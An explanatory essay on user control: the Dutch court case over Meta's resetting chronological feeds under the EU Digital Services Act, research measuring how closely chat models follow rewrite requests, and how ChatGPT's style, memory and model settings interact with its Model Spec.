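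The feed without profiling often shows posts from accounts the person follows, newest first. A list of the most popular posts in the country could also qualify. Neither is neutral; a chronological feed, for example, gives more space to accounts that post frequently. The platform can still record what the person does, as long as it doesn't use that record to choose or order the posts in this feed. Article 38 also doesn't require platforms to show this feed first, so the profiled feed can remain the default.

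Article 27 requires platforms to explain in plain language the main criteria that determine what people see. If a platform offers several feed options, including one without profiling, it must let people select and change their preferred one directly and easily, in the section of the app where the ranking happens. Article 25 bans "dark patterns", meaning designs that mislead people or impair their ability to choose.

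These rules leave room for disagreement about what it means to select a preferred option. A narrow reading requires only a switch that people can use whenever they like, while a broader one also requires the platform to remember their choice.

### A choice that did not last

*Dutch court orders Meta to ensure Dutch users' right* (Golunova, 2025) describes how Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights organisation, took Meta to court. It first complained to the Irish regulator in April 2025, together with other European groups. When Meta refused its demands, the organisation sued in Amsterdam that September.

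Bits of Freedom's *Uittreksel voor het Centraal Register voor Collectieve Acties* (2025), an official extract from the summons, says Meta had let people switch to a chronological feed since March 2022. But the apps reset the choice when people closed them, and people had to go back to the ranked feed to read their direct messages. The choice of chronological comments also lasted only one post.

The judge went through the apps screen by screen to see whether people could reach the alternative easily. CADE Project's *Amsterdam court orders Meta to make no-profiling feeds easy to choose* gives the results:

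| Screen | Where the option was | Easy enough to reach? |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram home, iPhone and website | On the screen, beside "For You" | Yes |
| Instagram home, Android | Behind the Instagram logo | No |
| Instagram Reels | Behind a label, or visible only after swiping | No |
| Facebook home | In a separate menu | No |
| Facebook comments | On the screen, beside "Most relevant" | Yes |
| Facebook Reels | Nowhere | No |

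Even where the option was easy to reach, it didn't stay on. Suppose a woman opens Instagram ten times a day and selects the chronological feed once, on Monday morning. For that session, the contingency (ΔP) is close to 1, because she gets the chronological feed and would not have got it otherwise. Over the week, however, she gets it in one session out of 70, and she would have to select it every time to get it in all of them.

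The reset resembles the mode changes that surprised Sarter and Woods's pilots, since the app changes state without a command. A social media user can recover much more easily than a pilot, but may not notice the change. *Awareness, Navigation, and Use of Feed Control Settings Online* (Hsu, Vaccaro and colleagues, 2020) describes an earlier study of Facebook users who had set their feed to chronological order and didn't know that Facebook automatically returned it to "Top Stories" after some time. They had used a real control correctly, but their belief about its setting became false later, when they had no reason to check.

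### The ruling and the order

The judge ruled against Meta on October 2, 2025. *Ineffective by design* (Fabbri, 2026) quotes the main reasoning. The judge reasoned that a person has to actively choose a feed without profiling, so moving to another part of the app can't count as a deliberate decision to undo that choice. The judge added that having to choose repeatedly causes "choice fatigue" and infringes people's autonomy. The judge therefore adopted the broader reading of Article 27 and found the resets contrary to Article 25 as well.

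The ruling gave Meta two weeks to do two things for Dutch users, which the Amsterdam Court of Appeal (2026) later restated:

- Keep a user's choice of feed when the user moves to another section, or closes the app or website and opens it again.
- Make the option without profiling directly and easily accessible on the four screens that had failed.

Meta would owe Bits of Freedom €100,000 for each day it did not fully comply, up to €5 million. Dutch users won a setting that stays as they left it, but the judge refused some other requests, including one for labels that would tell people when a feed was profiled.

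Meta had told the judge that the changes would be radical and take six to twelve months. Bits of Freedom thought two weeks was enough and pointed out that X, Bluesky and LinkedIn already remembered people's choices. On October 28, the day before the Dutch parliamentary election, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal (2025) suspended the order until the end of the year. Meta now expected to finish by January 31, and argued that the changes affected the core of its systems and needed security testing and approval from Apple and Google. The court accepted that a faster, temporary fix would save little time and carry greater risks.

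Meta released the changes 96 days after the ruling, on January 6, 2026. That was far longer than Bits of Freedom had said it would take, but only about half of Meta's lowest estimate. Because of the delay, people voted before the changes arrived, although the election was one reason the case had been urgent.

Meta asked for the order to expire after the election but also said that it could not comply before then. Fabbri concludes that Meta did not intend to comply at all. That goes too far, because defendants often make arguments that would be inconsistent if combined. More persuasively, Fabbri says that Meta contested only procedural aspects of the case and never argued that its controls were effective.

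### The appeal

Meta appealed but dropped its substantive objections one working day before the hearing, according to *Court again rules in favour of Bits of Freedom* from EDRi, a network of European digital rights groups. Meta told the court that it still disagreed about the DSA and would argue the point in full proceedings. The appeal judgment of March 10, 2026 therefore deals mainly with urgency and penalties, and doesn't independently confirm that the resets were illegal.

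The judges upheld the order and raised the maximum penalty to €10 million. At €100,000 a day, Meta would have reached the old limit after 50 days, and the judges thought this too weak an incentive for a company with its finances. Bits of Freedom had asked for €100 million.

The judges also considered a small "v" beside "For You" on the iPhone version of Instagram, which opens a menu with the other feeds. Bits of Freedom argued that people wouldn't understand the symbol. The judges found it plausible enough that they would, because many apps use it for a drop-down menu. The judges may be right, but a short test in which people tried to find the other feeds would have been better evidence.

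The judges did not decide another complaint from Bits of Freedom, that people who chose the feed without profiling lost important functions, because the organization had not made a legal claim based on it. The order requires Meta to preserve a user's choice of feed, but not to remove such side effects.

About 4% of users were not due to see the new design until mid-March, because Meta was still fixing technical problems. Bits of Freedom writes in *Vanaf nu is de keuze aan jou, niet aan Meta* ("From now on the choice is yours, not Meta's", 2026) that it had used Meta's platforms more than ever in the preceding months, because it wanted to know whether Meta was carrying out the orders.

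The Dutch victory is not final. Fabbri reports that Meta has appealed to the Dutch Supreme Court, which will check how the lower courts applied the law without reassessing the facts. The Dutch government, in an answer published by the lower house of parliament, notes that the EU's Court of Justice makes the final decision on how to interpret the DSA. The order covers only the Netherlands, and as of July 2026 the European Commission had not issued guidance on how platforms should apply Article 27(3).

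### What auditors check

Besides court cases, the annual independent audits that the DSA requires of very large platforms can also reveal that a setting fails to last. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) examined the first audit reports on YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, which came out in late 2024. Its analysis covered Articles 27(3) and 38, among other rules.

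The auditors followed an international standard that grew out of financial auditing. They could inspect documents and samples of code, interview staff, seek confirmation from third parties, and watch a procedure or carry it out themselves. The aim is to confirm that a control exists and works as documented when they check it. This is reasonable for a company's accounts, because an approval process that works today will probably work tomorrow unless someone changes it.

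A feed is harder to audit in this way. An auditor can confirm that a chronological option exists and that people can reach it, but this doesn't show whether the option will still be on tomorrow, how much it changes what people see, or whether they understand it. To discover a reset, the auditor also has to select the option, close the app and open it again, which would take about a minute.

Solarova and colleagues found that the auditors used inconsistent methods and often lacked technical depth. The rules partly explain this, since they require only that evidence be relevant, sufficient and reliable. Platforms' explanations can also mislead an auditor. In an earlier study that the paper cites, TikTok gave "You commented on similar videos" as the reason for 34% of the videos it showed to accounts that had never commented.

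The paper recommends testing platforms with simulated users, as in the sock-puppet audits of YouTube and TikTok. That would suit the Dutch problem well, because a script could open an app hundreds of times, record which feed appears, and compare the posts in the two feeds. But it can't show whether people know the option exists.

### Whether people find the settings

Hsu and colleagues studied that question on the desktop version of Facebook in 2019. In an online survey, 75 people saw descriptions of 35 settings, 24 real and 11 invented, and said whether each one existed. About half did no better than random guessing. Most participants assumed that Facebook had no settings for personalising the ads in their feeds, although it did.

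Another 36 people tried to find particular settings. All of them struggled with at least one, and many misinterpreted what the settings did. But when the researchers walked them through the settings for their own feeds, 94% changed something. As with YouTube's "Not interested" button, low use of a setting is therefore poor evidence that people don't want it.

The tour probably encouraged changes, because the researchers showed each setting to people who had agreed to discuss it. Facebook has also redesigned its menus since then. The finding about awareness will probably outlast the details about where people got lost, since people can't look for an option they assume doesn't exist.

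### What changes when people leave the ranked feed

The best-known experiment on chronological feeds took place around the 2020 US election. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) ran it with Meta on 23,391 Facebook users and 21,373 Instagram users who had agreed to take part, and reported it in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* They randomly assigned some users to a chronological feed for three months, while the rest kept the ranked one.

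People with the chronological feed spent roughly a fifth less time on Facebook and a tenth less on Instagram. On Facebook, the share of political content rose by about 15% and the share from untrustworthy sources by more than two thirds, while uncivil content fell by almost half. Political knowledge and polarisation did not change measurably. The switch thus had a large influence on the feed, though users who opt out of an algorithm might not welcome all of the changes.

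The increase in untrustworthy content may be larger than it would be in ordinary times. Bagchi and colleagues (2024) pointed out that Meta introduced emergency measures around the election to reduce misinformation in its ranked feeds. If those feeds contained less misinformation than usual, the chronological ones would look worse by comparison.

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli et al., 2025) compared the posts that Twitter's ranking algorithm picked for people with those they would have seen in chronological order. The political posts the algorithm picked contained more anger and more hostility towards the other side. People slightly preferred the algorithm's picks overall, but not its political ones. A person could therefore reasonably want a chronological feed for politics and a ranked one for everything else, which a single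 switch doesn't allow.

A later experiment on the same platform, by then called X, suggests that leaving a ranked feed doesn't undo all of its influence. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned active American users to a ranked or chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Users who moved from the chronological feed to the ranked one became more engaged and shifted towards conservative positions on some issues, but those who moved the other way showed no comparable shift back.

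This is partly because the ranked feed led people to follow more conservative activists, whom they kept following after the ranking was turned off. A chronological feed orders posts without profiling, but it draws them from a list of accounts that earlier profiling may have helped to build. To remove that influence, a user also has to change which accounts they follow.

### Going back

People may return to a ranked feed because they prefer it, and the lower use in Meta's experiment and the slight overall preference on Twitter make this plausible. But Instagram's chronological feed lacked direct access to messages, so some people may have gone back to the ranked feed to reach their messages and stayed because the app didn't restore their choice. Until January 2026, a count of Dutch users in each feed would have mixed these people with those who returned because they preferred the ranked feed.

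Fabbri asks whether people will use their new control. In August 2025, the Commission sought contractors to study how often people switch to feeds without profiling or adjust their recommendations in other ways. Because the Dutch order doesn't apply in Belgium, Meta could compare how many people in each country choose the chronological feed and still have it a month later. If many more Dutch users keep it, the resets were overriding a preference that people already had.

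## Tests of how closely chat models follow a request to rewrite text

Steerability is how closely a user can move a model's output to what they asked for. A chat model asked to make an email more formal will usually do so, but it may make the email too formal or not formal enough, and may also make it longer and harder to read. In a 2025 test, a strong model's rewrites typically changed the text about as much in unrequested ways as in the requested one. In another test, people had five tries at steering a chat model towards a target, and their last try was no closer than their first.

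### Texts and requests as points

In *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025) scored texts on four dimensions. Each scale runs from 0 to 1 and covers the middle 95% of scores in a collection of 8,303 news articles, Reddit posts, synopses and passages from books.

| Dimension | What the formula uses | Value at 0 | Value at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading difficulty | Words per sentence and syllables per word | US school grade 2.8 | Grade 12.9 |
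| Formality | Share of nouns, adjectives, prepositions and articles, compared with pronouns, verbs, adverbs and interjections | 40.4 | 69.1 |
| Lexical diversity | Average number of words before the vocabulary becomes repetitive | 44.8 | 128.5 |
| Length | Number of words | 78 | 1,509 |

A text is then a point with four coordinates, and a request is another point. If s is the original text, r is the requested point, o is the output and vertical bars mean distance, then

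steering error = |r − o|

miscalibration = (part of r − o along the line from s to r) ÷ |r − s|

orthogonality = (part of r − o at right angles to that line) ÷ |o − s|

All three ignore signs, so doing too much counts the same as doing too little.

Suppose a teacher has a passage that scores 0.4 for both reading difficulty and formality. She asks a chat model to raise the difficulty to 0.7, roughly from a seventh-grade to a tenth-grade level, without changing the formality. The model returns a passage that scores 0.6 on both.

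| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Steering error | √(0.1² + 0.2²) | 0.22 |
| Miscalibration | 0.1 ÷ 0.3 | 0.33 |
| Orthogonality | 0.2 ÷ √(0.2² + 0.2²) | 0.71 |

The model made the passage harder to read by two thirds as much as the user asked. As a side effect, it made the passage more formal by the same amount. Orthogonality is the sine of the angle between the requested change and the actual change. Here that angle is 45 degrees, so orthogonality is 0.71.

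### What happened with 2,048 requests

Chang and colleagues generated 32 requests for each of 64 texts, all of them requests to change three of the dimensions and leave the fourth alone. The prompts were ordinary instructions, such as to make a text longer and more formal, with "slightly" added for changes below 0.2 and "much" for changes above 0.5. The models included OpenAI models from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4.1 and o3-mini, Meta's Llama 3 family, Qwen3, and smaller models derived from DeepSeek-R1.

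The largest Llama model, Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters, had a median steering error of 0.452. GPT-4.1 did slightly better at 0.429, and picking a random level on every dimension gave 0.770. Random choice uses neither the original text nor the request, so it is easy to beat. Returning the original text unchanged would be a more informative comparison.

Larger models were better at judging how much to change the text. Median miscalibration fell from 0.667 for the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 to 0.455 for the 70-billion-parameter version. Orthogonality hardly improved with size in any of the model families, and it was still 0.718 for Llama 3.3, an angle of about 46 degrees.

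One reason is that the models tended to change some dimensions together. When the prompt asked for harder text and didn't mention formality, Llama 3.3 tended to make the text more formal too. Its median steering error was 0.404 when the prompt asked it to move difficulty and formality in the same direction, and 0.535 when the prompt asked for opposite directions. A lawyer who wants a contract explained in formal but simple language is therefore asking for one of the combinations that are harder for the model.

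Chang and colleagues treat orthogonality as a measure of side effects, but it also rises when a model makes the requested changes in the wrong proportions. If the teacher had asked for equal increases in difficulty and formality, and the model had raised only the difficulty, orthogonality would again be 0.71, even though the model had changed nothing she wanted left alone. Every request in this test involved three changes, so some of the high orthogonality probably comes from models neglecting requested changes rather than making unrequested ones.

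### Better prompts, more attempts and further training

The researchers tried three remedies on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. More detailed prompts brought the amount of change closer to what was requested. The best prompt, which added specific advice such as combining short sentences, cut median miscalibration from 0.667 to 0.444. Orthogonality, which measures unrequested changes, stayed high with every prompt. Telling the model not to change anything else reduced it somewhat but made the requested changes less accurate.

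Picking the best of several outputs worked better. With four attempts per request, the small model's median error fell to 0.404, below GPT-4.1's with a single attempt. The small model could therefore produce good rewrites, but it seldom did so on the first attempt. Returns diminished quickly, since each doubling of the number of attempts, up to 128, lowered the error by at most 0.031. An ordinary user would also have to read and judge every version, whereas the researchers used formulas.

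The third remedy was reinforcement learning, with a reward for low steering error. It covered only two dimensions, difficulty and formality, and each request was to change one of them. These are averages over 1,024 requests:

| | Steering error | Miscalibration | Orthogonality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.300 | 0.986 | 0.147 |
| Before training, best of 128 | 0.210 | 0.683 | 0.121 |
| After training | 0.119 | 0.294 | 0.160 |

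Training made the model much better at doing what the prompt asked but did not reduce side effects. The low orthogonality before training is a little misleading because the model returned 13% of the texts word for word at that stage. A copied text has no side effects and a miscalibration of 1.

Chang and colleagues also report that training taught the model to control the two dimensions more independently, because it removed the gap in orthogonality between requests that moved them together and requests that moved them apart. The averages don't really support this, because the gap closed mainly when the model got worse at the easier requests, which moved the dimensions together. Orthogonality for those requests worsened from 0.216 to 0.322, while for the opposed requests it barely changed, from 0.330 to 0.317.

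### People with five tries

Chang's prompts came from a template, so they can't show what a person achieves by looking at the output and trying again. Vafa, Bentley and colleagues (2025), in *What's Producible May Not Be Reachable*, let people do this. A person may fail to get what they want because the model can't produce it or because they can't steer the model to produce it. To rule out the first explanation, the researchers used targets that the same model had already produced.

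In the experiment with chat models, 62 people saw a news headline and a target version that a model had rewritten in a particular style. They had five attempts to get the model to turn the original into the target. The models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.3 and two versions of Gemini. Other people then rated how satisfied they would be with the result if they had wanted the target. They chose "very satisfied" about 17% of the time, and the average rating was 2.54 out of 4, about midway between "somewhat unsatisfied" and "somewhat satisfied". The last attempt was closer to the target than the first in 47% of cases, which is no better than chance.

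The task was harder than most real rewriting tasks. The researchers banned people from using any word that appeared in the target headline but not in the original, to stop them from dictating the target. Outside the study, someone who wants a particular word in a headline can normally ask for it. People also rarely need one exact headline, and might be happy with several others.

A larger experiment used ten image generators and 554 target images. Raters were unsatisfied with 60% of the attempts, and in 62% of cases the fifth image was closer to the target than the first. The researchers then checked how much of people's progress came from learning to steer the generators. They gave GPT-4o each person's first prompt, without the target or any of the images, and asked it for more detailed variations. When GPT-4o had as many attempts as the person, its best variation achieved 52% of the improvement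 that people achieved with their best attempt. With 20 attempts, it achieved 87%.

About half of the progress a person sees between her first image and her best would have come from rewording the prompt without looking, though she may credit her careful rewording. Vafa and colleagues didn't ask the people who steered how much control they felt, so whether they overestimated it is unknown.

In a further experiment with 500 people and an older image generator, some participants wrote new prompts to get closer to a target image, while others chose between suggested variations of their current image. Choosing worked better. When reinforcement learning determined how different the suggestions were, the average gain in similarity to the target was more than twice as large as with prompts. The final image was closer to the target than the first 74% of the time, compared with 55% with prompts. It's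 often easier to recognize the right picture than to describe it, and the same may be true of a paragraph, but the experiment didn't cover text.

### Crude measures and vague words

The formulas in Chang's test measure something narrower than what people mean by "formal" or "hard to read". For example, when asked to make a news story about a television talent show much more informal, the trained model filled it with "like" and "totally". The average sentence grew from 23 words to 33, which raised the story's measured reading level from grade 9.9 to 12.6, the end of high school, though few readers would place it at that level.

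Chang and colleagues compared the formulas with the judgements of a language model that saw each text before and after rewriting. The two agreed on the direction of change 84% of the time for length, 73% for difficulty and for formality, and 67% for lexical diversity, where guessing would give about 50%. These figures cast some doubt on the formulas, but the judge was the small Llama model, and some of the disagreements were probably its mistakes. Human ratings would have been a better check. The human raters in Vafa's experiments were also hard to satisfy, so poor steerability isn't just a product of the formulas.

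The wording of the requests is a smaller problem. "Slightly more formal" has no exact size, so the researchers set a range of acceptable change for each wording. If a prompt asked for a change without "slightly" or "much", any change between 0.2 and 0.5 counted as correct. The researchers didn't give the models these ranges, which may have inflated the measured miscalibration. This is a weaker explanation for why a request about difficulty also changed the formality.

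Specifying the target as a number instead of in words doesn't solve the problem either. In *GenCtrl*, Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026) asked small open models for stories with a given level of formality on a scale from 0 to 1. After each attempt, the prompt included the story's score and whether it was too formal or too informal. Without examples, none of three models could reach the full range within five turns. All three tended towards formal text, and they often overshot the target instead of getting steadily closer. In a test of larger versions of one of them, even the version with 14 billion parameters missed the target by about 0.25 on average, compared with 0.33 for random scores.

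A formality score of 0.3 is hard to interpret without having seen a text with that score. Adding five examples to the first prompt improved the results greatly. Two of the three models could then reach every level, and the better one typically missed the target by only 0.09. Users who want a particular style will probably get more from pasting in a few samples than from searching for the right adjective.

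The lean towards formality also appears in *Compositional Activation Steering Across Languages and Behaviors with Contextual Gates* (2026), which tested nine models. Prompts for formal text scored an average of 99.2 out of 100, while prompts for informal text averaged 41.5. The score combines success with whether the answer stayed relevant. Averaging the results for both kinds of request would hide that the control works well for formal text and badly for informal text.

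### Reading levels and newer models

Nobody appears to have published results from Chang's test for the leading models of 2026, so how far the error has fallen since GPT-4.1 is unknown. Other tests have measured some of the same things.

In *A Closed-Loop Control Architecture for Reliable Constraint Satisfaction in LLM Text Generation* (2026), Zhou, Siddeeq and colleagues asked GPT-5 mini, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Flash to write passages of a given length at one of five reading levels. The lengths were off by only 7% to 12% on average, partly because the software retried when a passage was too long or too short. But just 21% to 32% of the passages were at the right level. Easy passages came out too easy and hard ones far too hard. Passages at the middle level, meant for grades 10 to 12, scored around grade 17. The paper doesn't print the prompt, which may not have specified the grades for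 each level.

The researchers then added a loop in which code scored a passage, the model changed some words or sentences, and the code kept the edit only if it brought the score closer to the target and preserved enough of the names, numbers and keywords. The loop put 92.5% to 98.8% of passages at the right level, after fewer than two rounds of edits on average. This result isn't strictly comparable with the earlier one, because the loop started from existing passages. The loop also chose edits using the same formula that the researchers used to score the final text, so it may have improved the scores without making the text suit its intended readers. The check on names, numbers and keywords could miss serious errors, since changing "increased by 20 percent" to "decreased by 20 percent" keeps the number.

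Still, the loop achieved with less computation what Chang's small model needed many attempts to do. No model in these tests could measure its own drafts before answering. Assistants that can run code could do this, so they may already match a requested reading level or word count much more reliably than these results suggest.

Engineers can also steer an open model through activation steering, which alters the model's internal activity as it writes. So far this has not worked better than prompting. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) compared the two on three small models and found that prompts worked better overall and stayed effective as the requests became more specific. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) weighed the effect of each method against eleven kinds of side effect on two Gemma 2 models and found that no form of activation steering had a better trade-off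 than a prompt.

### Asking a model to leave things alone

The newest evidence on side effects in leading models comes from *Voice Under Revision* (van Nuenen, 2026). In March 2026, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rewrote 300 personal stories, many from Reddit or recorded interviews. Each model received three separate prompts, to improve the story, to improve it while preserving the author's voice, and just to rewrite it.

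Van Nuenen measured 13 features of style. When the prompt was to improve the story, each feature shifted in the same direction in all three models. On average, contractions fell by 31% and words such as "I" and "my" by 9%, while commas rose by 67%. The share of stories with at least one dash rose from 26% to 72%. Asking for a plain rewrite instead produced almost the same pattern.

These changes aren't necessarily side effects, because someone who asks for an improvement lets the model decide what to change. The request to preserve the author's voice is a better test. It reduced the average shift by 32%, from 1.11 standard deviations to 0.76, but its effect varied widely by feature. It did little to stop the models from removing first-person words, and it led GPT-5.4 and Claude to add a few contractions. The three models also differed a good deal. GPT-5.4 changed the stories least under every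 prompt, so the choice of model can matter more than the wording of the request.

A model can change what a text says even when asked for minimal edits. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) gave three smaller models 86 student essays about self-driving cars, with an expert's comments on each. When told to make only necessary corrections, the models still cut pronouns by 31% to 56%. The students typically changed the share of any part of speech by less than 5% when they revised their own essays using the same comments.

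In one essay, a student argued that America might not be ready for self-driving cars because their advantages didn't outweigh their drawbacks. Claude Haiku, asked only to correct the grammar, wrote that the drawbacks didn't outweigh the advantages, but kept the conclusion that America wasn't ready. A writer who trusted the model to change only the grammar and skimmed the result could easily have missed the reversal.

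Abdulhai and colleagues also asked 100 people to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness, and gave 55 of them a chat model to use as they liked. About half of the 55 let it write much of the text. They rated their essays as less creative and much less in their own voice than people without a model did, but were just as satisfied with the results. Their essays were also 69% more likely to take no side.

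People chose how much to rely on the model, and those with no strong opinion may have been more willing to let it write for them. But these writers could tell that the text no longer sounded like them, and they were no less satisfied. A company that judged its writing assistant by satisfaction alone would have missed the loss of control its users had noticed.

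## ChatGPT's settings for style, memory and model

Asking for a rewrite affects a single text, but ChatGPT, OpenAI's chat assistant, also has settings that apply across conversations. A student who wants calm answers without emojis can ask for them once. These settings probably rely on prompts, and prompts of that kind do change a model's tone. But other instructions can override the settings, and a warmer tone may come with more mistakes. In September 2025, OpenAI overrode some users' choice of model, and many of them had to work out for themselves what had happened.

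### What people can set

| Setting | What the user decides |
|---|---|
| Personality | The overall style: Default, Professional, Friendly, Candid, Quirky, Efficient or Cynical |
| Characteristics | More, Default or Less for warmth, enthusiasm, headers and lists, and emojis |
| Custom instructions | Anything the user types about how ChatGPT should respond |
| Memory | Whether ChatGPT saves details about the user and draws on them later |
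| Model | Which of the available models answers |

OpenAI listed these seven personalities in June 2026, and the four characteristics were current in December. According to OpenAI, a new personality takes effect in all chats, including old ones. OpenAI's *Characteristics in ChatGPT* presents characteristics, which are finer adjustments, as a way to change the "vibe", including brevity, while keeping "the same capabilities". But none of the four controls brevity, so a user who wants shorter answers has to pick the Efficient personality, write a custom instruction or ask each time.

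OpenAI's sample answers for these settings show how hard it is to change an answer's tone without changing its content. For a question about preparing for a job interview, the warmer sample recommends strong stories, practice and curiosity, while the less warm one also mentions researching the company and confirming the logistics. For a question about whether someone could teach a raccoon to use a tennis racket, the Default answer is "Technically… maybe", the Cynical one is a grudging yes, and the Candid one is "not really". The samples are promotional and don't measure the settings' average effects, but the advice a reader took away would depend on which sample they saw.

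### How a setting reaches the model

A language model receives text and produces more text, so the simplest way to make it warmer is to add a sentence telling it to be warm. Companies already add a system prompt, which contains standing instructions that users normally can't see and that take precedence over what users type. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (Neumann, Pi and Singh, 2026) gives the example of a system prompt that forbids copyrighted content, so the model refuses when a user asks for a picture of Mario and Luigi.

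In its guides to personalities and characteristics, OpenAI explains what the settings are for and what they interact with, but not how they reach the model. They probably reach it as added text, but this is an inference. Neumann and colleagues count style settings and preset personas among the controls that work through prompts, and place most of them at the bottom of the hierarchy of instructions. OpenAI's descriptions of the characteristics also read like instructions to a model. For example, the one for less warmth begins "Keep the same response length and completeness".

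The number of combinations is further evidence that the style settings work through prompts. Seven personalities and four characteristics with three positions each give 7 × 3⁴ = 567 possible styles, and OpenAI is unlikely to have trained a separate model for each. It could use activation steering, but prompts have generally worked better in tests.

Memory probably works similarly, with software selecting stored details and adding them to the text. The model setting instead determines which model receives the text. If the software applies that setting, the user fully controls which model answers, but not what it writes.

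On this account, a style setting is one instruction among many, and it changes an answer only as far as the model follows it. The other instructions can also change without the user knowing. Neumann and colleagues describe how xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, edited Grok's system prompt several times within a week in July 2025, adding and removing lines about political correctness and independence from the company's views. A setting that worked well might therefore have a different effect a few days later, even if the user had changed nothing.

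### What can override a setting

Suppose the student once told ChatGPT that she prefers serious, professional answers, and it saved this as a memory. Months later she picks the Quirky personality. According to OpenAI, a conflicting memory or an instruction she gives during a conversation can override a personality or make it less noticeable. If she has forgotten the memory, she may well conclude that the personality setting is broken.

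OpenAI says that when a user asks for an email, a résumé, a social media post or code, ChatGPT follows the user's instructions and the context, and not necessarily the chosen personality. This is sensible for someone who uses the Cynical personality and has to write to her landlord. But OpenAI recommends the Professional personality for workplace communication, so users could easily expect it to govern the emails they ask for.

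OpenAI says only that characteristics work "alongside" the personality, custom instructions and saved memories, and gives no order of priority. Someone who combines the Efficient personality with more enthusiasm and a custom instruction to explain everything in detail will have to test the combination to see which settings prevail.

The Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how it wants its models to behave, takes precedence over all of these settings. OpenAI issued a new version on October 29, 2026, and introduced it in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. The Spec's chain of command determines what the model should do when instructions from OpenAI, developers and users conflict. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct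 the model's work within both.

*OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) describes most of the rules as defaults that users and developers can change, with firm limits only where people need protection. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of default: those that users must override explicitly, and weaker ones, called guidelines, that hints in the context can also override. The student can therefore get rid of emojis, but can't get an answer that the firm limits forbid by choosing a different personality.

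The October version leaves more room for users' style preferences because OpenAI retired most of its detailed style rules. It keeps a stronger default of approaching questions objectively. A user can ask the model to argue one side, but the model should not take that side merely because it infers that she would like to hear it. On paper, then, the model should not treat a request for warmth as a request for agreement.

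The Spec also has new rules on memory and other context, which the German site KIberblick summarises in KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026):

- Preferences that the model infers from context never override explicit instructions at the same or a higher level.
- The model should not treat a one-off request as a lasting preference unless the user says that it is one.
- It should not claim to have saved, deleted or forgotten something if it doesn't know.
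- It should answer questions about how it used context fully and correctly.

The second rule prevents a user who asks for one silly poem from getting silly answers for a month. But it also means that if a user corrects ChatGPT's tone several times and believes she has taught it something, her corrections may not last beyond the conversation.

KIberblick mentions another principle, that users should never have to wonder whether they would have got a better answer without personalisation. Whether personalisation changed the answer is a question of actual influence, and a user can't tell from the reply alone. She would have to ask the same question again with memory turned off, preferably several times, since answers vary even when the settings stay the same.

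A model could also override instructions by guessing what the person really wants. The Spec warns against this in a passage Mowshowitz quotes. If a user wants to send an angry email, the model can point out that she might regret it, but should not treat its prediction of her later view as a decision she has already made. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and give little guidance for hard cases. A conflict between a request for kindness and an unwelcome truth is surely a hard case.

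The Model Spec describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave. OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec, so we can't tell from it what happens when a given user changes a particular setting.

### Whether the tone changes as requested

In *Psychological Steering in LLMs*, Banayeeanzade, Tak and colleagues (2025) tested how well prompts and other methods can make a model express an emotion, such as joy, anger or pride. They steered small and medium-sized open models and gave them open-ended tasks, such as completing an ambiguous story. GPT-4o then labeled the emotion in each response and rated its fluency from 1 to 5. In a separate multiple-choice test, the steered models had to pick their own current emotion.

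These are some of the results for an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1:

| Method | Strength | Texts with the intended emotion | Picked the intended emotion from the list | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Medium | 74.6% | 100% | 4.9 |
| Instruction | High | 77.5% | 100% | 4.8 |
| Instruction with examples | Medium | 84.6% | 100% | 4.7 |
| Instruction with examples | High | 87.3% | 100% | 4.6 |
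| Activation steering in all layers | 0.55 | 72.7% | 1.7% | 4.5 |
| Activation steering in all layers | 0.80 | 92.4% | 33.8% | 2.4 |

Plain instructions worked about three quarters of the time, and examples helped, as in the tests of formality. The influence is probably large, but its exact size depends on how often an unsteered model would express the same emotion by chance.

Asking for more intensity added less than three percentage points. The stronger wording made the tone seem stronger but hardly changed which words the models produced when completing word fragments or recalling words from a list. Banayeeanzade and colleagues conclude that prompts are effective but offer limited control over intensity. If ChatGPT's characteristics work through prompts, a three-position menu may be about as fine as the method allows. A slider from 0 to 100 would look more precise but might not give users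 finer control.

The multiple-choice results show that a model's answers about itself can differ from how it writes. Prompted models always picked the right emotion, even though about a quarter of the texts they wrote after a plain instruction didn't express it. With strong activation steering, nearly all the texts expressed the right emotion, but the model usually picked a different one. KIberblick suggests testing the new Spec by asking ChatGPT why it personalised an answer. The reply may be accurate, but comparing answers with and without the personalisation would provide much better evidence.

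These models are much smaller than the ones behind ChatGPT, and joy or anger is further from a model's usual tone than a little extra warmth. The percentages therefore don't measure how often ChatGPT's menus work.

### Em dashes and long conversations

An instruction not to use em dashes is unusually easy to check. For a long time, users complained that ChatGPT kept using them even when their custom instructions told it not to. In November 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced on X that ChatGPT now followed this instruction, which implied that it hadn't before. These users had judged their influence correctly because they could see each failure, whereas someone who presses "Not interested" never learns which videos the button kept away.

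Altman gave no success rate, and an instruction that the model follows fairly reliably can still seem not to work. Suppose an answer has 20 places where the model would normally use a dash, and the model follows the ban in 99% of them. The chance of an answer without any dashes is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%, so a user who reads ten such answers would have an 87% chance of seeing at least one dash.

The frequent em dashes that drew complaints continued after the fix, as the extra dashes in van Nuenen's rewritten stories show. OpenAI's sample answers for the warmth and enthusiasm settings also contain em dashes.

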